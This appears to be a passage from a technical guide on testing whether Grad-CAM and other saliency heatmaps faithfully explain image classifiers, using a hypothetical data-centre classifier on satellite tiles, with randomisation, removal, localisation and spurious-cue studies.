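Grad-CAM passed both tests. Its heatmaps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, and the highlights became more disconnected when they trained the network on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM failed because its images stayed the same however much of the network they randomised. Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, which also failed and behaves much like an edge detector.

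The result can depend on how the maps are compared. Integrated Gradients, a method that multiplies each pixel by an average of gradients, still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation between the randomised and original maps stayed high when the signs of their values were ignored, but fell to zero almost immediately when the signs were included.

Grad-CAM's pass is also not clear-cut. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed high, close to the values for the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so two of its maps can share large dark areas even if their bright areas differ. If both maps are zero throughout a patch, the two fractions in the SSIM formula are $c_1/c_1$ and $c_2/c_2$, so the similarity there is exactly 1.

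Passing the test shows that a heatmap depends on the weights, but not that it represents their effect correctly. If we reversed every Grad-CAM heatmap so that the brightest places became the darkest, the reversed maps would change just as much when the weights changed. We would expect Grad-CAM to pass on a standard ResNet, because its channel weights are the last layer's weights divided by the number of cells, and randomising that layer replaces all of them.

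Failing a randomisation test is more informative than passing it. If a data-centre classifier's heatmaps look the same after its weights are randomised, an analyst can't use the heatmaps to find out whether it learned to recognise fans or roofs.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

A method can also fail a test because the images are too simple. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit because the rest of the picture is empty, and a trained network should respond to it because the digit determines the class. If the two heatmaps look alike, the cause may be the choice of picture rather than the method.

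To distinguish between these explanations, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the addition. In a task with photographs, they placed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the class. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks, so it passed the test it had failed before.

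Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods if researchers choose the tasks carefully. They examined only Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients, but the choice of images matters for Grad-CAM too. A tile with a data hall, a warehouse and a car park would be a better test image than one with a single data hall in an empty field, where even an untrained network may respond mainly to the hall.

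Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change under randomisation. They compared several methods on the randomisation test and on an occlusion test that replaced the highest-rated patches with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation test but clearly better on the occlusion test.

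The SSIM formula partly explains the conflict. If two heatmaps are unrelated noise, their covariance is close to zero while their variances are large, so the second fraction is very small and the maps count as almost completely different. A method that produces noise therefore scores very well on this test. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which raises their score.

Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful heatmap should sometimes change little when the top layers are randomised. The lower layers stay intact, so the same places still activate them strongly. Suppose a group of cells over the cooling yard is at least ten times as active as an equally large group over the roof, and the next layer gets random weights with a mean of zero. By one of their theorems, the roof cells have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than the yard cells to a positive sum in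 that layer. The yard will probably still dominate the output, even though the network can no longer recognise a data centre.

ResNet heatmaps can also stay similar after a layer is randomised because each block adds its input to its output, which lets information bypass that layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. The network had changed only partly, so a heatmap that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

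They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the heatmap at all. Their main comparison doesn't include Grad-CAM, but the argument about activations should apply to it, since Grad-CAM multiplies the activations by channel weights. None of these tests would rule out deliberate manipulation, because people can alter images or networks to change a heatmap while keeping the predictions almost the same.

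### Deletion and insertion

Removal tests check faithfulness more directly because they measure changes in the classifier's output. Deletion removes the areas brightest in the heatmap first, while insertion starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the areas in the same order. Both record the class probability after each step.

In a hypothetical data-centre tile, a cooling yard, a roof, a substation and a car park each fill one quarter. Heatmap A ranks them in that order. Heatmap B has the same ranking, except that the roof is first and the yard second. The classifier gives "data centre" a probability of 0.90 for the intact tile and 0.10 for an empty one.

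| Quarters removed or restored | Deletion with A | Deletion with B | Insertion with A | Insertion with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Area under the curve | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

We calculate the area by averaging the probabilities at the start and end of each step, then taking the mean over the four steps. For deletion with A, this gives (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.375. A good heatmap has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion, so A does better on both.

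The two heatmaps differ only in the first step. Removing the yard lowers the probability by 0.40, while removing the roof lowers it by 0.10. The test uses only the order of the places, so a heatmap that rated the yard ten times as important as the roof would get the same result as one that rated it slightly more important.

As in the occlusion test, part of the fall of 0.40 may come from the unfamiliar blank square rather than from the loss of the yard. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, but the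 original network couldn't use it.

A comparison with random removal helps, and the riot study in the previous section lacked one. But it only partly solves the problem, because removing a compact highlighted region makes an image unfamiliar in a different way than removing scattered pixels does. For a data-centre tile, the random comparison should remove a patch of the same size and shape from elsewhere in the tile.

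### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to deal with the unfamiliar images. It works as follows for each heatmap method.

1. Compute a heatmap for every training image and every test image.
2. Replace the brightest 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
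4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A method does well if the accuracy of the new networks falls sharply. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks at each of five levels, or 25 per method and dataset. They didn't test Grad-CAM. Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random removal, although they had seemed to find important pixels when the networks weren't retrained. Two methods that combine the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image did much better.

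Although retraining solves one problem, it means the test no longer examines the network that produced the heatmaps. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this point and describes the result as more of an indicator of how well a method identifies the dataset's key features. Suppose the data-centre classifier relies entirely on roofs and its heatmaps correctly show this. If we remove the roofs from all the tiles, a new classifier can learn to recognise cooling towers instead and may be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the original heatmaps a bad score even though they are faithful to the original classifier.

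Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model and that redundant features can hide the effect of removal. They expect the accuracy to drop once the heatmap has marked all the redundant features. In this example the accuracy would never drop, because the first classifier doesn't use the towers and nothing would lead its heatmaps to mark them.

The same difficulty appears in an artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to support retraining. Only four of its 16 inputs contain a signal about the class, but all 16 contain some of the same random noise. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that contain no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed the same until all twelve were gone and the four useful inputs began to disappear.

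A linear model fitted to these data should use the other twelve inputs to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the signal. If so, the original model did depend on them, and the fall in accuracy without retraining correctly showed this, contrary to Hooker and colleagues' conclusion that the test without retraining is misleading. Retraining instead tests which inputs a new model would need.

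Removing pixels may also help the new network classify the tiles. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels can serve as cues. If the heatmaps of data-centre tiles usually mark a long strip beside a building, the altered tiles will have a blank strip there, and the new network can recognise the class by the strip's shape.

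*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports another weakness that matters especially for Grad-CAM: ROAR gives better scores to maps that remove pixels in blocks. The paper compares removing random scattered pixels with removing a single random rectangle from photographs of birds. Neither choice uses any information about the network.

| Share of the photograph removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing a rectangle |
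|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't do this when the whole bird is missing. The rectangle therefore lowers accuracy much more and looks like the better explanation.

Song and colleagues also blurred the maps of several methods before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the network, because the program that does it has access only to the map. In the notation of information theory, with $A$ for the original map, $\tilde{A}$ for the blurred map, $X$ for the image and $Z$ for the network and the explanation method,

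$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \leq I(Z; A \mid X)$$

where $I$ measures how much the map reveals about $Z$ once the image is known. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A later version of the test, called ROAD, was designed to reduce the influence of the shape of the removed area, but blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons there too.

They also prove that a map can score better on ROAR after losing all its information about the network. Their example has two random pixels, and the first determines the class. The original map marks the first pixel half of the time and the second pixel otherwise, depending on the network. A map that always marks the first pixel contains no information about the network, but it gets a better ROAR score because removing the marked pixel always removes the class information.

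Grad-CAM heatmaps come from a coarse grid and have smooth, connected highlights, which should give them an advantage in ROAR. They have done well on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found Grad-CAM among the methods that clearly outperformed the rest. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found it among the best, slightly ahead of the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM's smoothness was responsible, and the difference largely disappeared when they smoothed their own method's maps. Good ROAR scores are therefore weak evidence that Grad-CAM explains a network better than methods with finer maps.

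The ordinary deletion test is more relevant for an analyst checking one particular data-centre classifier, even though the altered images are unfamiliar to the classifier. The analyst can repeat the test with different fillings for the deleted area, such as a blurred copy of the tile and a patch of ordinary ground from another tile. If the probability falls with every filling, the loss of the original content is a more likely cause than an artefact of any one filling.

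### Comparing heatmaps with human marks

Localisation tests compare a heatmap with an object's outline, without altering the image or the model. The simplest is the pointing game, which scores the share of heatmaps whose brightest point falls on the object. This score means little unless we know how large the objects are. A randomly placed point would hit a data hall that fills 90% of a tile 90% of the time, but would hit a cooling yard that fills 5% of a tile only 5% of the time, so a score of 70% would be impressive for the cooling yard.

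The pointing game also uses only one point, the heatmap's maximum. Other tests measure how much of the highlighted area lies inside the object's outline, but the result then depends on the threshold for what counts as highlighted.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding. It measured how much each heatmap overlapped the outline and how often the heatmap's highest point fell inside it (the pointing game). Grad-CAM generally located the findings better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and complex shapes, as we would expect from Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

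The benchmark matters to a doctor who wants to use heatmaps to find disease. It doesn't measure how faithful the heatmaps are to the classifier, because a poor match may come from the heatmap, the classifier, or both. Suppose we compare heatmaps from two data-centre classifiers with outlines of cooling yards. If one classifier responds to cooling yards and the other to car parks, faithful heatmaps will match the outlines well only for the first.

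| Heatmap | Classifier that responds to cooling yards | Classifier that responds to car parks |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Bright on the yard, high score | Bright on the car park, low score |
| Always marks the cooling yard | Bright on the yard, high score | Bright on the yard, high score |

The faithful heatmap should score badly for the second classifier, because the low score reflects a flaw in the classifier. A heatmap that always marked the yard would score better but hide the flaw. Localisation is useful evidence of faithfulness only if the analyst already knows that the classifier relies on the outlined object, which is what they are trying to find out. Researchers can avoid this problem by training classifiers on images with a planted cue, as the next section describes.

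### Testing the tests on remote-sensing images

Most of these tests come from work on everyday photographs. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) examines whether the usual metrics work on remote-sensing images. It cites a review which found that only 16 of about 200 publications on explaining remote-sensing models evaluated their explanations quantitatively.

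They used three collections in which an image can have several land-cover labels, such as forest, farmland and urban land.

| Dataset | Image size | Ground resolution | Number of classes | Average labels per image | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet, Europe | 120 by 120 pixels | 10 m | 19 | 2.95 | ResNet-50 |
| DeepGlobe, South and South-East Asia | 120 by 120 pixels | 0.5 m | 6 | 1.71 | ResNet-18 |
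| Five Billion Pixels, China | 256 by 256 pixels | 4 m | 24 | 2.61 | ResNet-18 |

DeepGlobe images have the same resolution as the tiles in the data-centre example, but each covers only 60 by 60 metres, so a standard ResNet would produce a grid of 4 by 4 cells for each image.

Klotz and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the occlusion test, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, and included maps of random numbers as a control. LIME hides random combinations of segments and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. LRP passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. DeepLIFT similarly divides the difference between the image's score and that of a reference image.

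They evaluated these maps with ten metrics. Before trusting the results, they tested the metrics with MetaQuantus, a procedure that adds random noise to the images or to the network's weights. If the noise is too weak to change the predicted class, a good metric should give scores similar to those it gave before and rank the methods in the same order. If the noise is strong enough to change the predicted class, the metric's scores should get worse. MetaQuantus combines these results into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is ideal.

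| Metric | What it measures | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Largest change in the map after slight noise in the image | 0.79 |
| Average sensitivity | Average change in the map after slight noise in the image | 0.68 |
| Model parameter randomisation | Increase in the map's complexity when all weights are random | 0.68 |
| Complexity | How evenly importance is spread over the pixels, measured by entropy | 0.63 |
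| Random logit | Similarity between the maps for two different classes | 0.60 |
| Iterative removal of features | Fall in the prediction as the most important segments disappear | 0.60 |
| Sparseness | How strongly importance is concentrated in a few pixels | 0.57 |
| Faithfulness estimate | Correlation between the importance of pixels and the effect of removing them | 0.56 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Share of the outlined area covered by the highest-rated pixels | 0.52 |
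| Top-K intersection | Share of the $K$ highest-rated pixels inside the outline | 0.51 |

The two localisation metrics came last. Land-cover classes often fill an entire image, and then every pixel lies inside the outline. The top-K intersection is

$$\frac{|\text{top } K \text{ pixels} \cap \text{outlined pixels}|}{K}$$

so it equals 1 for any heatmap, including random numbers. It stays at 1 even after strong noise has changed the network's prediction. The problem was most visible on DeepGlobe, where images have the fewest labels. The data-centre example has the same problem in tiles filled with roof if the outline covers the whole facility, but not if it covers only the cooling equipment.

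The complexity metrics also depend on how much of the image the class covers. In an image filled with forest, the occlusion map highlighted all the trees and got a sparseness of 0.08, while an LRP map that highlighted one small area got 0.47. Higher sparseness counts as better, although the occlusion map is easy to understand and the LRP map is misleading.

The metrics based on removal were unreliable for a different reason. In one DeepGlobe image, covering part of a field with a black square raised the probability of farmland from 0.90 to 0.99. The black square was unlike the training images, and plenty of farmland was still visible. With most of the image covered, the probability was still 0.38. In another image, removing the 10% of pixels with the highest importance left the probability of farmland at 0.98, and removing 50% reduced it only to 0.64. These metrics give a heatmap a worse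 score when the probability falls this slowly, even if the heatmap correctly shows that every part of the field supports the class.

Klotz and colleagues found a partial remedy when they tested the iterative removal metric on BigEarthNet. They tried different fillings for the removed segments and also reversed the order, removing the least important segments first.

| Order of removal | Filling | Reliability |
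|---|---|---|
| Least important first | Mean value | 0.75 |
| Most important first | Mean value | 0.64 |
| Most important first | Black | 0.61 |
| Most important first | Uniform | 0.58 |

The reverse order, which hides the places the heatmap ranks least important first, helps when a class has several sources of evidence. In a tile with two cooling yards, it should keep both yards visible for as long as possible. The probability should stay high until the end if the heatmap is right, and fall early if the heatmap has missed something important.

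### How Grad-CAM performed

Klotz and colleagues converted all ten metrics so that higher values are better, and Grad-CAM had the highest average across them. It also came first when they used only the best metric from each of their five categories.

| Metric | Grad-CAM | Best other method | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.65 | 0.75 (occlusion) | 0.44 |
| Iterative removal of features | 0.65 | 0.68 (occlusion) | 0.57 |
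| Average sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.69 (occlusion) | 0.84 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.96 | 1.00 (DeepLIFT) | 0.78 |
| Top-K intersection | 0.74 | 0.69 (occlusion) | 0.59 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.48 | 0.47 (LRP and occlusion) | 0.37 |
| Sparseness | 0.43 | 0.71 (DeepLIFT) | 0.19 |
| Complexity | 0.42 | 0.50 (LIME) | 0.03 |
| Random logit | 0.83 | 0.82 (occlusion) | 0.97 |
| Model parameter randomisation | 0.49 | 0.66 (DeepLIFT) | 0.36 |

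On this dataset, Grad-CAM was rarely far behind the best method, but it led clearly only on the top-K intersection, the least reliable metric. This lead in localisation means less on the other datasets, where Grad-CAM scored only slightly higher than random numbers (0.50 against 0.47 on BigEarthNet, and 0.48 against 0.45 on Five Billion Pixels).

The faithfulness results are more encouraging. Grad-CAM scored better than random numbers on both faithfulness metrics in all three datasets, and it had the highest faithfulness estimate on BigEarthNet, 0.73. Occlusion had the highest average on this metric, but it has a built-in advantage because it measures importance by covering parts of the image, and the metric does much the same. Grad-CAM was also faster, taking 0.12 seconds per explanation on DeepGlobe, compared with 2.04 seconds for occlusion and 28.63 seconds for LIME.

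The scores for random maps show a problem with the ranking of the metrics. MetaQuantus ranks average sensitivity among the most reliable metrics, but average sensitivity scored random maps above every real method on two of the three datasets. For the random logit metric, random maps came first on all three datasets, because the maps for two classes have nothing in common if both are noise. Binder and colleagues had predicted this kind of result. MetaQuantus tests whether a metric behaves consistently, and a metric can consistently measure something other than faithfulness.

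A heatmap can score well on any of the robustness metrics without reflecting the classifier. A program that ignored the classifier and always drew a bright spot in the middle of the tile would get a perfect score, because noise in the image would never move the spot. Grad-CAM's high scores may partly result from its coarse grid, since slight changes tend to average out over large cells. An overall average that includes these metrics therefore doesn't rank methods by faithfulness.

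Klotz and colleagues also argue that Grad-CAM works poorly on images with several objects of the same class, because it averages the objects' different gradients into one weight per channel. They cite a scene with five aeroplanes in which it marked only one. This explanation shouldn't apply to the ResNets in their experiments if the program uses the feature maps that enter the final pooling layer, because averaging the gradients there loses no information. If Grad-CAM misses an aeroplane on such a network, the cause is more likely to be weak activation or the scaling of the heatmap.

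They recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point for remote-sensing images because it is fast, easy to interpret and scores well on many metrics. To evaluate heatmaps, they prefer robustness and randomisation metrics. For removal tests, they advise removing the least important places first and filling the removed places with mean values. They would use localisation metrics only with accurate outlines, and preferably ones that account for class size. They caution that the results are only indicative, since a reliable metric may not be valid and nobody has a correct explanation to compare the heatmaps with.

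For the data-centre classifier, removal tests are more useful than robustness metrics. An analyst needs to know whether the highlighted place affects the score, and a stable heatmap can consistently highlight a place that doesn't. If the removed area is filled with the mean colour, the fill may look like a roof, as a grey square can. Before using that colour, the analyst should check how the classifier scores a tile filled entirely with it.

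## From a highlighted place to the feature the model uses

Suppose a heatmap is bright along the northern edge of a data hall's roof, and covering this strip lowers the classifier's score whatever the analyst fills it with. The strip then clearly affects the score, but the classifier may have responded to the roof's pale colour, its texture, its straight outline, its size, the shadow along the wall or the cooling units there.

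### Place and property

All these properties share the same few cells, and each cell of the heatmap has only one number, the sum of the contributions from all the feature maps. A value of 6 can be 5 from a feature map that responds to fans plus 1 from a feature map that responds to the edges of large roofs, or the reverse, and the heatmap looks the same.

A finer heatmap would narrow down the place but still not show which feature the classifier uses. Even if a map marked every pixel of a fan and nothing else, the classifier could be responding to a dark circle or to a pattern that repeats every two metres. An analyst could look at the feature maps separately, but would then have to work out what each of the 2,048 maps in a ResNet-50 responds to.

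Building size is especially hard to read from a heatmap because it has no location of its own. A feature map that responds to large roofs may be most active in the middle of the roof or along one edge. If cooling units stand along that edge, the model will seem to be responding to them.

### Correlated cues

Most training tiles with cooling units also show a large roof, so two networks can be equally accurate while one relies on the units and the other on the roof. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof uses the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rank the same features differently. Here, a ranking that is right for the network that relies on cooling units is wrong for the one that relies on roofs.

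This rules out a general answer to what classifiers learn from these tiles. It doesn't prevent an analyst from finding out what one trained network responds to, though retraining the network from a different random start may change the answer.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that giving each feature its own number can fail even for very simple functions that contain a single group of correlated features. It proposes giving the whole group one number instead. For the data-centre tile, one number for the units, the roof edge and the shadow together would be more accurate than three separate numbers, but the analyst wants to know which of the three matters.

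### Evidence without a location

Some cues, such as image sharpness, are spread across the whole tile. If the data-centre tiles came from newer and sharper satellite images than the other tiles, the classifier could use sharpness to tell them apart. The heatmap might then be bright wherever sharpness shows most, such as on the crisp edges of chillers, and an analyst would conclude that the classifier recognises chillers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a real case in which a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner.

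A classifier can also use the absence of something. Suppose the class score starts from a bias of 3, roofs add nothing, and lorries at loading bays subtract 4. A tile with a roof and no lorries scores 3, and a tile with lorries scores −1. The absence of lorries decides the label, but the signed raw map of the tile without them is zero everywhere because the map leaves out the bias.

The network processed the dark areas of such a map just as thoroughly as the bright ones, but the dark areas didn't contribute to the result. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* that a standard convolutional network processes the entire image, unlike a person, who looks closely at only a few places.

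### The choice of examples

Reports usually show only a few heatmaps, and it is easy to pick ones that look right. If cooling equipment covers a fifth of the average tile, heatmaps that highlight random spots will still look convincing on about 40 of 200 tiles. An analyst should therefore choose the examples at random, include tiles the classifier got wrong, and state how often the highlight fell on the equipment and how often it would by chance.

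Müller and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a network less when it used areas that made no sense to them, even though it performed no worse. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) describes how researchers at first compared saliency methods mainly by how clear the maps looked. She counts Grad-CAM among the methods that nobody had evaluated quantitatively. This overlooks the localisation and occlusion results in the original Grad-CAM paper, but her description fits many later uses of the method.

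### Cases in which heatmaps exposed a spurious cue

Heatmaps have nevertheless helped researchers find cues they had missed. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 network, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell doctors from nurses, using the 250 most relevant pictures for each class from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on the test set.

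The Grad-CAM maps were bright on faces and hairstyles, and the network mistook several female doctors for nurses and several male nurses for doctors. In the search results used for training, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors to the training set while keeping the size of each class the same. The retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and in the published examples its maps were bright on white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

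The heatmaps highlighted the face, but a face shows age, expression and headwear as well as gender. Gender became the likely cue because it fitted the errors and the make-up of the training pictures, and the retraining then tested this explanation. The test is imperfect because Selvaraju and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for men and women, and the new pictures may have helped in other ways.

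The network probably didn't rely on gender alone. A classifier that did would get 78% of the doctors and 93% of the nurses right on pictures like those in the training set, or 85.5% overall. If each class in the test set had equal numbers of men and women, that classifier's accuracy there would fall to 50%, well below the network's 82%.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognised horses partly by a watermark. Many of the horse pictures came from one source and had its watermark in a corner, where the heatmaps were bright. When the researchers removed the watermark, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, not Grad-CAM,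 and the classifier was not a convolutional network.

The title refers to a horse that seemed to have learned to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse was in fact reading subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer when it couldn't see the questioner's face.

The watermark is an unusually easy case because no part of the horse is in that corner of the picture. Using any property of the watermark to classify the image was a mistake, so knowing the highlighted place was almost enough to identify the mistake. A highlighted roof is much harder to interpret because every data centre has a roof, and the cooling units often stand on it or right beside it.

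### Planted cues

In both cases, the researchers noticed something odd and then confirmed it. To find out how often heatmaps would reveal a cue that nobody suspects, Adebayo and colleagues planted cues in training images and checked whether explanations revealed them. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag only to images of children before puberty.

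To verify that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the marked class. For a cue $c$ and a marked class $j$, this gives

$$\text{cue score} = P\left(\text{prediction for } x \text{ with } c \text{ added} = j \;\middle|\; \text{prediction for } x \neq j\right)$$

A network counted as reliant on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class. This test doesn't require a heatmap, and an analyst can use it on any classifier once they have a suspected cue to add.

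The study tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. It didn't test Grad-CAM. The table gives the structural similarity between maps for the hand X-rays with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Maps compared | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
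|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network on tagged images, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network on tagged images, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and clean networks on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Reliant and clean networks on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that the maps mark the tag when the network relies on it and the image contains it. But the clean network's maps also mark the tag somewhat, which would cause false alarms. On the dog pictures, plain gradients matched the tag-only map better for the clean network (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71).

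The bottom row represents an analyst who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give this analyst no warning. This is convincing for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps were nearly the same for both networks. For the other methods, the maps were only weakly similar. However, separately trained networks may produce different maps even if both are clean, and an analyst normally has no second classifier for comparison.

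*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of clean and reliant networks. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. Such a comparison can show that the maps contain information about the cue, but not that a person would notice it.

The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes. All four methods performed poorly on it even when the researchers knew what to look for.

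### Whether users noticed the cues

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw the output of a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

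| Shown to participants | Clean network, uninformed | Clean network, informed | Reliant network, uninformed | Reliant network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The heatmaps had some effect, since the median rating for the reliant network was 3 with heatmaps and 4 without. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a typical participant with heatmaps was undecided about a network that should have been rejected. Telling participants about possible cues did not change the median rating in the heatmap group.

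Only informed participants with the concept test, TCAV, rejected the reliant network. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a property the user defines with example images, such as pictures with a hospital tag. A program finds the direction in the network's activations that separates these examples from other images, then checks whether a small step in that direction raises the score. The result describes a property instead of a place, but the user has to think of the property first. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only medically meaningful concepts, the results for the reliant and clean networks were statistically indistinguishable.

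The successful cases shared conditions that the failures lacked. The cue was visible and confined to one place, the researchers looked at images that contained it, and they computed the heatmap for the class associated with it. They could also recognise the cue as out of place, as with the watermark, or connect it to a familiar bias, as with the nurses. A data-centre classifier that relies on large roofs meets only some of these conditions, because the roof is visible and appears in most of the images but doesn't look wrong when highlighted.

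### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit for methods that divide a model's output among its input features. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values always add up to the difference between the model's output for the image $x$ and its average output for a set of baseline images $\mu$:

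$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

An example with one feature, the brightness of a roof from 0 to 1, shows the problem. The baseline is a black roof with a score of 0, and the roof in the tile has a brightness of 0.8 and a score of 2 in both models. In model A, the score rises to 2 at a brightness of 0.5 and stays there. In model B, it rises to 3 at 0.7 and then falls, passing 2 at 0.8. A complete method gives the roof's brightness a value of 2 in both models, but making the roof slightly brighter leaves the score unchanged in model A and lowers it in model B.

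The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near $x$, for example that it ignores a feature or that it responds to it, and sees only the attribution values. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, both for the least favourable model. Then

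$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so the user can't be sure of doing better than guessing. The two main assumptions are that the baseline includes values outside the small range of changes the user asks about, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition.

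The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, which has no baseline images and removes negative values. The theorem comes closest to applying on a standard ResNet, where summing the signed raw map gives something like completeness, with a baseline in which all the last feature maps are zero. But if we treat the cells of those maps as the features, the rest of the network is a linear function, which is too simple to meet the second assumption. Bilodeau and colleagues say that most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

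A simpler version of their argument still applies. If a network that relies on fans and a network that relies on roof size produce the same Grad-CAM map for a tile, any rule that uses only this map has the same probability $p$ of answering "roof size" for both. It is right about the roof-size network with probability $p$ and about the fan network with probability $1-p$, which is again no better than guessing. This holds for one tile, but heatmaps of many tiles can distinguish the networks if the cooling units are sometimes far from the roof.

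Because the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each of three datasets of small images and tested whether attributions could be used to predict how changing a single pixel would affect the output. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to chance. It is hard to draw conclusions about Grad-CAM from these results, since nobody expects a coarse map to predict the effect of one pixel.

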